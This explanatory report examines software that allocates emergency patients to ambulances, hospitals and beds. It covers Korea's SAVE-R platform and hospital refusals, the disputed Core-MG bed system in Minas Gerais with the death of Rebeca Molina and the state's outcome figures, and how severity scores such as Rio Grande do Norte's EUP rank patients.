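# Risks of automated allocation of patients to specialists and hospital beds during emergencies

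## How emergency patients are matched to ambulances, specialists and beds

Emergency care depends on a series of matches between patients and scarce ambulances, hospitals, specialists and beds. Dispatchers, ambulance crews and doctors have long made these matches by telephone. Health services now use allocation systems for part of this work. These are programs that rank emergency patients or match them to any of these resources, including software that only advises as well as software that decides.

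Triage means sorting patients by urgency. Under-triage means rating a patient as less urgent than they are, and over-triage means rating them as more urgent. Dispatch means choosing an ambulance and sending it. An interhospital transfer moves a patient from one hospital to another that has the right bed or specialist, and bed coordination is the search across hospitals for that bed.

### One patient, four assignments

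Suppose a 68-year-old woman lives in a small town, an hour's drive from the nearest large hospital. At breakfast her speech slurs and her right arm goes limp. She is having a stroke, probably from a clot in a brain artery, but nobody knows that yet. Brain tissue dies while she waits for treatment, and she first needs a brain scan to tell a clot from a bleed. If it is a clot, she needs a drug to dissolve it or a specialist to pull it out through a catheter.

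Her husband calls the emergency number, and a dispatcher at the call centre makes the first assignment by choosing which ambulance to send. The dispatcher has little to go on except what the husband says. According to the review *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026), dispatchers judge the patient's condition, set a priority, allocate the ambulance and tell the caller what to do until it arrives. When the caller is vague, they rely on experience. Most of the software that researchers have built for this step is designed to recognise the illness. Of the 18 studies in the review, 11 dealt with recognising or classifying patients and only five with dispatch decisions. One program that monitors calls for cardiac arrest recognised it after a median of 72 seconds, compared with 94 for dispatchers, but in a randomised trial of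 similar alerts, dispatchers who received them did no better overall than those who did not.

When an ambulance crew find a patient with a drooping face and a weak arm, somebody must choose which hospital to take her to. In South Korea, that choice has traditionally involved the hospitals' doctors, as Lee explained in *South Korean teen’s death after 14 hospital rejections exposes ER crisis* (2025). For the most critical patients, according to Asia Business Daily, the crew first follow regional transport guidelines. If these are missing or do not work, the control centre of the 119 emergency service selects the hospital. If hospitals are slow to accept the patient, the centre can ask a regional situation room for help. The choice is based on what the crew have measured and what hospitals tell them about their beds and staff.

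SAVE-R, a platform from Kyungpook National University Hospital in Daegu, automates much of this second step. Asia Business Daily's *Daegu-Gyeongbuk Emergency Medical AX Technology Demonstration* describes how it handled a patient with chest pain in a staged demonstration in June 2026. A crew member read the vital signs aloud and the software entered them into a tablet. It graded the patient at level 2 of Pre-KTAS, the ambulance version of Korea's five-level triage scale, and identified a heart attack from a photograph of the ECG. It then compared the likely diagnosis with the resources of nearby hospitals and sent requests to six emergency rooms at once. A hospital took the patient by clicking "accept". The matching calculation includes free beds, severity, the treatment the patient will ultimately need, crowding, distance, medical history and whether a specialised team is available.

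임 (2026), in *복지부, 대구 구급차에 'AI' 심는다…이송·진료 전주기 실증*, adds that the platform ranks the hospitals and recommends a higher-level one if the patient gets worse on the way. The demonstration, held in an auditorium without traffic, took about four minutes from referral to completed transfer. A trial in 30 to 60 Daegu ambulances was due to start in the second half of 2026, using the tablets crews already carry.

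The third step is assigning the patient to a specialist team. Traditionally, an emergency doctor examines the patient, orders the scan and then phones whoever is on call. Software is mostly used here to pass on information. In Daegu, the emergency room's monitor sounded an alert before the ambulance arrived, so the cardiologists could read the tracing and prepare. AEGIS, a companion system from Samsung Medical Center, sorts the patient's history and suggests diagnoses and tests, which the doctor edits. No program in this chain picks the surgeon. The specialist is now in effect chosen when the hospital is chosen, so the hospital's report about its own staff matters a great deal.

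Suppose the crew took the woman to the small local hospital, which can scan her but cannot remove the clot. She now needs the fourth assignment, a bed elsewhere and a transfer to it. In the Brazilian state of Minas Gerais, her doctor would enter a request in a shared system, SUSfácilMG, with the diagnosis, test results, drugs given and distance from the major hospitals. Agência Minas' *Central que salva vidas*, a state government article from April 2024, describes the next steps. A regulating doctor at a public coordination centre reads the request, grades its severity and looks for a hospital in the region that can treat the case, such as one with dialysis for a patient with kidney failure. If information is missing, the regulating doctor asks for it through the system. The patient's doctor must update the request at least every 12 hours.

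Programs have begun to do some of this paperwork. Asia Business Daily's *AI Writes Transfer Requests and Connects Tertiary Hospitals When Emergency Patients Arrive* describes a scenario for a public hospital in Seoul in which software records the consultation and switches to a stroke protocol as the symptoms accumulate. Once the doctor decides to transfer the patient, the software writes the request.

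### Four kinds of tool

A fixed scoring rule uses a published method to turn a patient's measurements into a number. For example, the SOFA score (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment) gives each of six organ systems 0 to 4 points, with more points for worse function, for a total of 0 to 24. Anyone with the same measurements can calculate the score by hand.

A learned prediction is an estimate from a model that has found patterns in past cases. For example, a model might estimate the chance that a caller is describing a cardiac arrest. Somebody still has to choose the threshold at which the estimate triggers an action. One model in the review by Lee and colleagues estimates how long an ambulance will take, to help decide when to send a defibrillator by drone. None of the 11 studies that developed new models tested them on independent data from elsewhere.

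An optimiser assigns many patients to hospital places at once. It minimises a chosen total, such as travel time, while giving each patient one place and sending no hospital more patients than it can take. Suppose hospital X has one place left and hospital Y has several. Patient A is 20 minutes from X and 60 from Y; patient B is 15 minutes from X and 25 from Y. If B calls first and goes to the nearest hospital, A has to travel to Y, and the two journeys total 75 minutes. An optimiser that minimises total travel time sends B to Y and A to X, for a total of 45 minutes. B's journey is ten minutes longer than under the first arrangement, and A's is forty minutes shorter. The calculation cannot determine whether this is fair; the designers made that judgement when they chose to minimise total travel time. According to the published descriptions, SAVE-R ranks hospitals for one patient, so it is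 not an optimiser in this sense.

A language model can read or conduct the conversation, but only two of the 18 studies used one, and neither tested it in real emergencies. In the first, GPT-4o Mini, an older OpenAI model, agreed with paramedics 76.5% of the time about which of several ambulance requests was most urgent, and 93.8% of the time when the paramedics were unanimous. In the second, language models played both dispatcher and caller, and physicians found the advice appropriate in 91% of the simulated cases.

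Products often combine several of these methods. SAVE-R uses speech recognition, a machine-learning model that interprets the heart tracing, a triage scale and a ranking of hospitals. An error in recognizing a spoken symptom could therefore lower the patient's triage grade and change the list of hospitals.

### A ladder of automation

How much a tool decides is separate from how it calculates. For the woman with the stroke, the possibilities are roughly as follows.

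1. The system displays. The crew see which hospitals report free beds and work out the rest themselves.
2. The system ranks. The crew see the hospitals in order of suitability and pick one.
3. The system recommends. One hospital appears on the screen, and nothing happens until a person confirms it.
4. The system assigns unless a person objects. The ambulance has its destination, and a dispatcher or doctor has some limited time to change it.
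5. The system assigns outright.

The largest step is from the third rung, where a recommendation needs the dispatcher's approval, to the fourth, where an assignment goes ahead unless the dispatcher stops it. A dispatcher too busy to respond therefore lets the assignment through. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (Ye, Dineen et al., 2025) proposes a comparable scale for medical language models: inform, transform information, recommend, and act under supervision. At its highest level, the software may draft an order but must queue it for a person's signature, so the fourth and fifth rungs here lie beyond that scale. The paper also argues that each level inherits the unsolved problems of the levels below it. This applies to allocation, since an automatic assignment based on a wrong list of beds is no better than the list.

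Real systems do not always fit neatly into one level of automation. SAVE-R does more than recommend, because it sends requests to six hospitals without a phone call from the crew, but no hospital receives the patient until someone there clicks to accept.

"AI" in a news report may mean any of the four tools on any of the five rungs, as coverage of South Korea's planned national emergency transport platform shows. 서울신문's *AI로 '응급실 뺑뺑이' 막는다…구급차 갈 병원 실시간 배정* (2026) describes the platform as automatically assigning the ambulance's hospital. Two weeks later, 정's *응급이송 통합 AI 플랫폼 구축…'응급실 뺑뺑이' 사라질까* (2026) opened by describing AI that handles everything up to the choice of hospital in real time, but later described the platform as "supporting" that choice. The first description belongs on the fourth or fifth rung and the last perhaps on the second. An earlier system from Yonsei University's medical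 centre was described just as loosely. K-스마트시티 우수기술's *스마트 응급 의료 시스템* (2023), a government showcase, credits it with automatically selecting the nearest suitable hospital in a project that covered about 3,400 emergency cases. Yonsei researchers also ran the CONNECT-AI trial, which they reported in *A Novel Artificial Intelligence–Enhanced Digital Network for Prehospital Emergency Support* (2025).

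### Why health services want these tools

In October 2025 an 18-year-old student fell ill in Busan, and paramedics contacted as many as 14 hospitals, but none would take the student. Hospitals cited a lack of paediatric neurology or restrictions on treating minors in cardiac arrest. After nearly an hour in the ambulance, the student's heart stopped. Paramedics found a hospital on the fifteenth attempt, Lee reported, but the student was dead on arrival.

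Koreans call this emergency room ping-pong. The National Assembly Research Service prefers "phone ping-pong", because most of the delay comes from crews calling one hospital after another for permission. The Service says that during the COVID-19 pandemic, the practice of checking a hospital's capacity turned into a rule that crews need its approval first, according to Asia Business Daily's *"Selection" Authority for 119 Emergency Dispatch Control Center Needed*. In May 2023, after another death, the government promised to have crews check for free beds and surgeons before departure, according to Asia Business Daily's *"Accept All Emergency Patients"... Government and Ruling Party Prepare Measures Against Ambulance Circling*. Yet re-transfers by ambulance crews rose from 4,227 in 2023 to 5,657 in 2024, a year when junior doctors resigned en masse.

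Those counts are a rough measure of refusals. Some crews said they re-transferred a patient because the first hospital had completed its initial emergency care, and a critic in Asia Business Daily's *We Must Change the Perception That 'Emergency Room Ping-Pong' Is Caused by Hospitals Refusing Patients* argues that moving a patient on to a hospital that can resolve the emergency is a normal part of the system. The counts also probably miss refusals made by phone while the ambulance is stationary.

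Software that sends requests to six hospitals at once targets the delay caused by phoning them one at a time. In Busan, 14 calls took about an hour, or roughly four minutes per refusal. Simultaneous requests could have saved most of that time, but they could not have supplied a paediatric neurologist. In the first half of 2026, Korean hospitals posted 24,256 notices of restricted care, which crews use when choosing a destination, and gave lack of staff as the reason in 76.9% of them, according to 최 (2026), in *"인력이 부족해서"…'응급실 진료제약' 가장 많은 과는 소아청소년*.

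The same limit applies to stronger legal powers. 서울신문's *‘응급실 뺑뺑이’ 방지법, 본회의 통과…중앙에서 직접 병원 지정* (2026) reports that on 1 October 2026 parliament passed a law letting the central situation room and the 119 centres designate a hospital when a critically ill patient cannot find one in time. Regional pilots had already tried other ways of speeding up the choice. Emergency doctors replied, in 이데일리's *‘응급실 뺑뺑이 방지법’ 통과…현장 응급의사 “치료할 인력부터”* (2026), that a designated hospital without surgeons or intensive care beds will have to send the patient on again. The law gives the power to people in control rooms and does not itself automate anything. But if they work from a software ranking, a tool on the second rung has much more force than it had when hospitals could simply refuse.

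Brazil's reason for automating allocation is its long queue of admission requests. The state of Minas Gerais handled more than 1.3 million requests for hospital admission in 2023, including 79,143 for intensive care, or about 217 a day. Thirteen regional and four municipal centres share the work, and the centre for the Belo Horizonte region handles roughly a thousand requests in a 24-hour shift. Returning an incomplete form for correction can delay a patient's admission by two to four hours or more. A program that flags missing information when the bedside doctor submits the form would prevent this delay without ranking patients.

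An impersonal order of priority also guards against favouritism. Daniela Domingues, who heads the state's regulation of access to care, told Agência Minas that doctors or politicians used to send patients on whether or not they met clinical criteria. By then the state was planning to replace SUSfácilMG with an AI tool under a project called Regulação 4.0, and the state's Core-MG system has since become the subject of a dispute. The new tool could not add beds, so a better order would shorten the wait for some patients and lengthen it for others.

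Any allocation, by telephone or by software, has to answer five questions:

- How ill is the patient? The answer is an estimate from incomplete information, and it can go out of date within minutes.
- What is free? A bed counts only if it is empty now and has the nurses, equipment and specialist to go with it.
- What is suitable? The nearest hospital with room may be unable to give the treatment that this patient needs.
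- Who goes first? When two patients need the last place, someone has to choose between them or write the rule that does.
- How do the choices fit together? Two assignments that each look right can still claim the same bed, or leave a town without an ambulance.

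## The disputed bed system in Minas Gerais, Brazil

On 19 May 2026 the Brazilian state of Minas Gerais introduced Core-MG, a system for finding hospital beds, to replace the software its coordination centres had used for twenty years. By 1 July a family had blamed Core-MG for a woman's death, the city of Juiz de Fora had sued the state, and public prosecutors had criticised the system before the state legislature. The state reports shorter waits and 36% fewer deaths. Nearly all the evidence so far comes from the parties to the dispute.

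### From Regulação 4.0 to Core-MG

Thirteen regional centres had run the old system, SUSfácil, since 2006, each searching for beds among the public-sector hospitals of its own region. In 2022 the state health department began to review how they worked. It partnered with LAIS, a health technology laboratory at the Federal University of Rio Grande do Norte, to develop the replacement, Regulação 4.0. In October 2025 the project was still gathering technical requirements, according to Agência Minas' *Minas aprimora regulação para agilizar transferências e busca de leitos no SUS*. The health secretary, Fábio Baccheretti, said at the time that AI would help filter and cross-check data faster when searching for a bed. The plan also included a single coordination complex in Belo Horizonte, the state capital.

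For the university's side of the project, FUNPEC, the foundation that handles its contracts, issued *Requisitos técnicos para cotação e contratação* (2025), a specification for hiring a software company. It allowed 24 months for development and at least 12 more for support. The emergency module was to sort and prioritise patients, manage vacancies and transfers, and allow audits. Core-MG went live ten months after that specification, and only seven months after the state had described Regulação 4.0 as being at the requirements-gathering stage.

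Core-MG is probably the first release of Regulação 4.0 under another name. The state intended both systems to replace SUSfácil and centralise the work in Belo Horizonte. Five weeks after Core-MG's launch, LAIS was recruiting students and graduates for the same Minas Gerais project, and the tasks in LAIS/UFRN's *Edital nº 005/2026* (2026) included maintaining and improving digital health systems. But the state did not mention LAIS or Regulação 4.0 when it announced the launch, and LAIS did not mention Core-MG in its notice.

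The state may also have adapted an existing product, which would explain the speed. LAIS had already built a bed platform for its home state, Rio Grande do Norte, during the COVID-19 pandemic. HU-UFGD's *Regulação de pacientes adultos para clínica médica via CORE* (2025) shows that another state, Mato Grosso do Sul, had a bed system called CORE by March 2025, but the shared name is not evidence that the two systems use the same software.

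Municipalities had some notice of the change. The committee in which state and municipal officials agree on health policy had rules for access to "CORE Saúde MG" on its April 2026 agenda, which the state health department published (SES-MG, 2026). The department was scheduled to present the system to the committee on 17 June, four weeks after the launch (SES-MG, *330ª Reunião Ordinária da CIB-SUS/MG*, 2026).

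### How Core-MG ranks a request

Agência Minas' *Minas reduz espera por leitos e agiliza internações com nova plataforma*, the state's account published a month after the launch, describes a process in which Core-MG ranks patients and doctors make the decisions. The hospital requesting a transfer fills in mandatory fields. Core-MG applies care protocols to the answers, generates priority indicators and makes a first classification of the case. A regulating doctor then reassesses every request, considering the patient's severity, the kind of care needed and the compatible beds available. A doctor at the receiving hospital also looks at the patient's test results before accepting the transfer.

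The system looks for free and contingency beds by cross-checking information from hospitals. It is connected to the national registers of patients and health facilities. Its bed map is updated three times a day, according to Agência Minas' *Governo de Minas avança na modernização digital da regulação de leitos*, so an entry can be about eight hours old.

English-language reports call Core-MG an AI system, and the state had promised one. In March 2026 Baccheretti said that AI would help triage cases and regulate transfers between hospitals, but that it "does not replace the doctor", according to Agência Minas' *Saúde de Minas aposta em inteligência artificial para acelerar decisões*. However, the state did not use the term AI in either of its June announcements about Core-MG. FUNPEC's list of deliverables mentions AI only once, for analysing data to support scientific publications.

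The priority indicators could therefore come from a fixed scoring rule or from a learned model. A fixed rule would let an investigator recalculate a disputed score from the values the hospital entered, whereas recalculating a learned model's score would also require the version of the model that was running that day.

### The death of Rebeca Molina

Rebeca Cardoso Tenente Molina, 32, went into hospital on 2 June with what seemed to be gallstones. The hospital was in São João Nepomuceno, a small town in south-eastern Minas Gerais. Her condition quickly got worse and she needed intensive care. Her family went to court to speed up the transfer. After five days she was moved to an intensive care unit about 300 kilometres away, where she died within hours. Gizmodo's *Family Blames AI Hospital System After Woman Dies Waiting for ICU Bed* takes this account from MG1, a Brazilian news programme.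 The bed was in Oliveira, a town in Minas Gerais that Wilkins's *Woman's Death Blamed on Hospital's AI System* wrongly calls a state.

Molina's twin sister, the lawyer Sâmela Cardoso Tenente Furtado, blames the score. She told MG1 that Core-MG kept Molina's score at 6.8 when her condition merited a 10, so patients with scores of 6.9 or 8 went ahead of her. Furtado said the score did not rise even as worse test results were entered, and that doctors had "lost the autonomy to decide if a patient is very seriously ill".

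The state health department replied that staff had registered Molina immediately and that Core-MG had not fundamentally changed the criteria for transfers. It added that the choice of bed depends on the patient's needs as well as distance. According to the department's general description of the system, a regulating doctor reassesses every request, so software does not decide alone.

Furtado and the department may both be right, because Furtado means the bedside doctor, who saw Molina deteriorate, while the department means the regulating doctor, who works from the information in the system. Under SUSfácil, too, the bedside doctor sent in a request and a regulating doctor graded it. Core-MG adds a classification by software before the regulating doctor reads the case. The key question is whether a regulating doctor saw Molina's later test results and had the power to move her above 6.8. The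 state reported 4,500 requests a day in the first month, an average of one every 19 seconds, so the attention each gets depends heavily on how many doctors share the work.

The score could also have been wrong for reasons mostly unrelated to the formula. If the first form recorded gallstones, a gallstone protocol might reasonably have produced a moderate score. The failure would then be in the diagnosis or in how the system handled the updates. A learned model could have produced the same result, but nobody has established that one was involved.

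It is also unclear whether Molina would have got a bed sooner with a score of 10. The higher score would have helped only if a suitable intensive care bed came free during those five days and went to someone with a lower score. If every suitable bed within reach was full, she would still have had to wait, even at the top of the queue. An investigator could settle this with a list of the intensive care beds that opened that week and the scores of the patients who got them. FUNPEC's specification called for traceable records and audit trails, so that list should be recoverable if the developers of Core-MG followed the specification.

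The recorded cause of death is septic shock, a collapse of blood pressure caused by infection. According to the family, doctors were still investigating whether botulism, a poisoning that paralyses the muscles, had played a part. Early treatment matters in both conditions, so the five-day wait plausibly harmed her. But without a settled diagnosis, it is hard to say whether an earlier transfer would have saved her, or how early it would have had to be.

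### The lawsuit and the hearing

Juiz de Fora's hospitals treat complicated cases from across the state's south-east. The city sued the state on 9 June, as the news site Acessa.com reported in *Sistema SUSFácil gera embate entre Prefeitura de Juiz de Fora e Estado* (2026). The city argued that the state had changed systems without properly migrating the data, which made the queues hard to manage. It also complained that patients were going to more distant cities, where their families could not easily follow. It asked the court to make the state restore orderly referrals and to investigate the effects of the change. The state's lawyers declined to comment on a pending case, and no ruling is known so far.

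The city's health secretary, Jonathan Ferreira Tomaz, said that more than 700 people from other municipalities had arrived in recent days outside the usual referral route. He gave no figure for the weeks before the launch, so the size of the increase is uncertain. If the number is roughly right, doctors in small towns may have been sending patients straight to the nearest large city without waiting for an assignment. Those patients would have competed for beds with the patients Core-MG had ranked.

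*PJF move ação civil pública contra nova central estadual de regulação* (Zanella, 2026) reported on the suit and on the death of a mother of twins from Mar de Espanha who had been seeking a neurological intensive care bed. She may be Molina, so the two reports may describe the same death.

On 1 July the human rights committee of the state legislature held a public hearing. Some of the complaints, about vacancies that disappeared from the system and failures to exchange data, had already appeared in *Audiência debate impactos do novo sistema de regulação da saúde em Minas* (2026), a preview on Acessa.com. The fullest account of the hearing is Acessa.com's *Novo sistema de regulação da saúde em Minas é alvo de críticas* (2026).

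Josely Ramos Pontes, a public prosecutor for health, made the most specific criticism. She said that Core-MG held inconsistent information about which hospitals were accredited for which procedures, so it could send patients to hospitals without the right equipment or specialists. She had also received reports that staff had trouble registering people who had no identity documents. An unconscious patient found in the street may well have no documents, and patients cannot enter the queue until they are registered.

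Airton Carlos da Silva, a regulating doctor in Belo Horizonte, said that patients had gone to hospitals that could not treat them, though the report gives no number. He also described difficulties connecting the state's system with the city's. According to Silva, regulating doctors had no part in designing Core-MG and received too little training before its launch. He used to coordinate SUSfácil in the Belo Horizonte region, so he knows the work well but may also be attached to the old system.

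Several speakers objected to how the state had launched the system. Bella Gonçalves, the legislator who had asked for the hearing, said the state had not presented tests showing that Core-MG was safe. The State Health Council had proposed starting in regions with lower demand, but the health department introduced the system everywhere at once. A health workers' union asked the state's Court of Accounts, which audits public spending, to examine the roughly R$23 million spent on the launch.

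Poliana Cardoso Lopes, the deputy health secretary, replied that staff can register patients without documents, and promised to look into the prosecutors' reports. She and Pontes could both be right if the system has this function but poorly trained staff do not know how to use it. Lopes also acknowledged that staff without a university degree had at some point done work related to regulation, though she said this was not the department's current model. It is unclear from the account when they did this work or what it involved. If it continued after the launch, it would weaken the state's assurance that a doctor reassesses every request.

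### The state's figures

The state published its results in three instalments during June.

| Measure | SUSfácil | Core-MG | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per day, first days | 2,562 | 3,013 | 2 June |
| Regulated admissions per day, first days | 1,929 | 2,047 | 2 June |
| Requests per day, first month | about 2,500 | about 4,500 | 19 June |
| Deaths, first month against the same period of 2025 | no count given | 36% lower | 19 June |
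| Average time in the regulation queue | 2 h 45 min | 1 h 30 min | 24 June |

The rise in requests is hard to interpret. In the first days, admissions grew much more slowly than requests, so the number of admissions per 100 requests fell from 75 to 68. Some of the new requests may have been duplicates or for milder cases, and others may have come from patients who needed a bed and did not get one. The baseline is also in doubt. The state now says the old system, SUSfácil, received 2,500 requests a day, but it had earlier said that SUSfácil handled more than 1.1 million patients in 2024, or about 3,000 a day. Measured against the 2024 figure, the increase would be about 50% rather than 80%.

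The state's claim that Core-MG regulated the admission of more than 120,000 people in its first month has a similar problem. At the early rate of 2,047 admissions a day, the monthly total would be about 63,000. Agência Minas' later announcement, *Governo de Minas destaca avanços e recorde de investimentos na saúde pública*, refers to 120,000 patients "accompanied", which probably means that the figure counts requests.

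The figure of a 45% fall in queueing time also comes from that announcement. An average over all requests is a poor guide to waits in the most serious cases, because they are a small share of the total. A patient who waits five days, as Molina did, adds less than two minutes to the average for a day with 4,500 requests. The average may also leave out part of the wait. Core-MG records the time a request spends waiting for regulation separately from the time the receiving hospital spends considering it, and the state did not specify whether the "regulation queue" includes both.

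The fall in deaths would be the strongest argument for Core-MG if the system caused it. The state reported the percentage decrease but not the number of deaths in each year, and did not specify whether it counted only patients who died waiting for a bed or also those who died after reaching one. It also reported no adjustment for how ill the patients were in each year.

The state reported a drop in the number of deaths, which an influx of milder cases could not by itself produce. Such an influx would lower only the number of deaths per request. However, there may have been fewer severely ill patients in May and June 2026 than a year earlier, for example because of a milder season for respiratory infections. The state had also been adding capacity, and Lopes told the hearing that the number of intensive care beds had grown by 30% in recent years. If the change of systems disrupted the data,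 as Juiz de Fora alleges, some deaths may also be missing from the new records.

The shorter queue may explain much of the fall if the state counted only deaths in the queue. Suppose that 100 patients used to die at a steady rate during an average wait of 2 hours 45 minutes. If the wait shrinks to 1 hour 30 minutes, about 55 of them will die while waiting. The other 45 will already be in a bed by the time they would have died. The earlier bed may save some of them, but those who die in it will not be counted. Deaths in the queue would therefore fall by 45% even if the new system saved nobody. Molina died hours after reaching intensive care, so such a count would not include her.

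A better comparison would follow every patient for a fixed period after the request, say 30 days, and compare patients of similar severity in 2025 and 2026. The state has not published one. At the hearing, twelve days after the state had announced the 36% figure, prosecutors complained that they could not obtain the number of patients who had died waiting for a bed. The gradual launch that the State Health Council wanted would also have allowed a comparison with regions still using SUSfácil during the same weeks.

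### The municipalities' view by August

Officials outside Juiz de Fora also complained. At the end of June, mayors and health secretaries around Passos, in the south-west of the state, told the local newspaper Folha da Manhã that patients were waiting a long time for beds and were going to distant cities when a suitable service was available nearby. The state had claimed that Core-MG kept patients close to home whenever a compatible bed existed. The complaints do not prove that the system allocated beds badly, because a nearby hospital may offer the right service but have no free bed.

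Folha da Manhã went back to four of the municipalities after they had pressed the state for changes, and published their responses on 25 August. Passos, São Sebastião do Paraíso, Alpinópolis and São José da Barra said Core-MG had improved, mainly because communication with the central office in Belo Horizonte was better. But they said severely ill patients, orthopaedic patients and those who needed more complex treatment still waited a long time in some cases, and they also pointed to full hospitals. Four of 853 municipalities is a small sample, but their experience is compatible with the state's lower average wait, since the patients who still waited longest were those with the fewest suitable beds.

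## Severity scores: what the number measures

Allocation systems use a severity score, a number meant to express how ill a patient is, to order a queue. Rebeca Molina's family argued that she deserved a 10 and not a 6.8. Whether they were right depends on what the number was supposed to measure, and there are at least four candidates:

- Severity is how badly the patient's organs are working now.
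- Urgency is how fast delay does harm.
- Prognosis is the patient's chance of survival, usually assuming treatment.
- Expected benefit is how much the bed would improve that chance.

### Patients who differ in only one respect

A severity score doesn't always match how urgently a patient needs treatment. The woman with the stroke is losing brain tissue every minute, but she might score only a point or two out of 24 on SOFA. Soon after her speech slurs, her heart, lungs, liver and kidneys are still working normally. A man whose kidneys failed years ago can score four points for his kidneys alone, even though he can wait until tomorrow for his next dialysis session.

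Patients who are equally ill now may have very different prospects. For example, a 30-year-old with a severe asthma attack and an 80-year-old with end-stage lung disease may both be on ventilators at the same settings. They get the same SOFA points for their lungs, but the 30-year-old is much more likely to go home.

Prognosis and benefit are the easiest to confuse. Here are three invented patients who want the same intensive care bed:

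| Patient | Survival with the bed | Survival without it | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 95% | 93% | 2 percentage points |
| Bruno | 60% | 20% | 40 percentage points |
| Carla | 10% | 5% | 5 percentage points |

Ana would get the bed under a rule that favours the best prognosis, and Carla under one that favours the sickest patient, but Bruno would benefit far more than either of them. With 100 beds and 100 patients of each type, giving the beds to patients like Ana would save two extra lives, compared with five for patients like Carla and forty for patients like Bruno.

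Benefit is also the hardest of the four to measure. Each patient either gets the bed or does not, so nobody sees both outcomes. Estimating benefit therefore requires comparing similar patients who did and did not get a bed.

Brazilian guidance asks doctors to consider several of these things at once. The intensive care protocol of HUAP, a university hospital, lists the patient's need, condition and potential benefit as separate grounds for admission. The pandemic recommendations published by AMB (2021), the Brazilian Medical Association, follow a national rule that favours patients who are more likely to recover. Anyone designing a single score has to weigh these grounds against each other or leave some out.

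### The unified score of Rio Grande do Norte

The score used in Rio Grande do Norte, in north-eastern Brazil, is documented in much more detail than Core-MG's. The state used its unified prioritisation score (EUP, from the Portuguese) to order the queue for COVID-19 beds from 22 June 2020. There is no evidence that Core-MG uses the EUP, and the two scales seem to run in opposite directions. Patients with the lowest EUP went first, whereas Molina's family described a queue in which patients with higher scores went first.

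Bezerra (2023), in *Análise da utilização da Escala Quick Sequential Organ Failure Assessment*, explains the calculation:

1. The doctor works out a simplified SOFA score. For the lungs, a patient who needs up to two litres of oxygen a minute through a nasal tube gets 1 point, and one who needs a ventilator set above 40% oxygen gets 4. The total converts to between 1 and 4 points.
2. Another 1 to 4 points express the long-term outlook. Up to the age of 59, they come from the Charlson comorbidity index, which adds up chronic diseases (1 for heart failure, 6 for metastatic cancer). From the age of 60, they come from the Clinical Frailty Scale, which runs here from 1 for a very fit person to 8 for someone who is completely dependent and near the end of life.
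3. The two results add up to an EUP of between 2 and 8.

A doctoral thesis by Veras gives these conversions:

| Points | Simplified SOFA total | Charlson index (up to 59) | Frailty scale (60 and over) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 6 | 0–1 | 1–3 |
| 2 | 6–9 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 10–12 | 3–5 | 5–6 |
| 4 | over 12 | over 5 | 7–8 |

For example, a 66-year-old man with pneumonia might have slight confusion (1 point), low blood pressure (1), a need for four litres of oxygen a minute (2), slightly low platelets (1), slow blood clotting (2) and poor kidney function (2). These add up to 9, which converts to 2 points towards his EUP. He also needs help with his finances and heavy housework, which is level 5 on the frailty scale and adds 3 points. His EUP is therefore 5, so he waits behind everyone who scores 2, 3 or 4. Patients with the highest scores went mainly to palliative care beds, where they could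 still receive whatever curative treatment was available.

The published versions of the table differ in places. A Charlson index of 4 scores four points in Bezerra's thesis and three in Veras's table. Both theses also list the same low dose of norepinephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure, under both three points and four. This is probably a copying error, because the original SOFA gives four points only for higher doses. RegulaRN, the state's bed platform, calculated the EUP automatically, so its programmers must have chosen one reading.

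Doctors in Pernambuco, another state in the north-east, designed the score to save the most lives and the most years of life, as Bezerra, Mello and colleagues describe in *Prioritization to ensure care in COVID-19 pandemic*. They rejected both "first come, first served" and "sickest first", arguing that these rules can waste scarce resources in a catastrophe. An early draft put age first, and fewer than half of the specialists who reviewed it agreed on its crucial steps, mainly because they considered the priority given to age ageist. The final Pernambuco version replaced age with a measure of how well the patient functions day to day, and used age only to break ties.

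In the version used in Rio Grande do Norte, age affects the score again because it determines which scale applies. A 59-year-old woman with metastatic cancer who is still active, needs no help and has well-functioning organs gets four points for the cancer and one for her organs, for an EUP of 5. When she turns 60, she is scored on the frailty scale instead, which gives her one point in place of the four and lowers her EUP to 2. She moves from the middle of the queue to the front without any change in her health. The Pernambuco score avoids this by using whichever of the two scales gives the worse result.

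The EUP mostly measures prognosis, and does so fairly well. The table below shows how many patients died at each score. The general figures, from *Artificial intelligence applied to bed regulation in Rio Grande do Norte* (Barreto, Farias and colleagues, 2024), cover ward and intensive care patients between October 2021 and January 2024. Veras's figures cover only COVID-19 patients in intensive care.

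| EUP | Died, general patients | Died, COVID-19 intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 38% |
| 3 | 15% | 40% |
| 4 | 25% | 53% |
| 5 | 35% | 60% |
| 6 | 56% | 60% |
| 7 | 67% | 69% |
| 8 | 78% | 83% (5 of 6) |

Andrade, Cecilio and colleagues (2023), in *Análise da acurácia do escore unificado de triagem*, tested the Pernambuco score (EUP) on 714 COVID-19 patients over 60 and found that it had a moderate ability to predict death within 28 days. Death rates rise with the score in both the COVID-19 group and the general group, but a given score does not correspond to a fixed risk. A patient with an EUP of 2 was about seven times as likely to die in the COVID-19 group as in the general one. Among the COVID-19 patients, the score barely distinguished the risk of death at 2 from the risk at 3, and did not distinguish the risk at 5 from the risk at 6.

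The death rate fell after Rio Grande do Norte introduced the EUP. According to Bezerra's thesis, 63% of 332 COVID-19 patients died in the 51 days before the change, compared with 47% of 581 in an equal period afterwards. This is weak evidence that the score saved lives. Treatment improved the same month, when doctors learned that the steroid dexamethasone reduced deaths among patients on ventilators. Also, if a score sends more patients like Ana and fewer like Carla to intensive care, the death rate there will fall even if the total number of survivors does not change.

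The state used five priority classes for its general intensive care queue and took the earliest request first within each class. Patients who need life support are in class 1 if they have good prospects and class 2 if they do not. Patients who need close monitoring are in classes 3 and 4, divided the same way, and dying patients are in class 5. These classes at least separate severity from prognosis, though two patients in the same class can differ a great deal. A background document on these rules, published by CFM, the national medical council, acknowledges that most recommendations on admission and triage have little evidence behind them.

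### The RegulaRN machine-learning study

Barreto and colleagues also used RegulaRN's records to train models that predict whether a patient will be discharged or die. Of 47,056 bed requests, they kept 38,023 after removing newborns, incomplete records and outcomes such as transfers. They used 80% of these for training and 20% for testing. The most accurate of their seven models, XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, predicted the outcome correctly 87.8% of the time.

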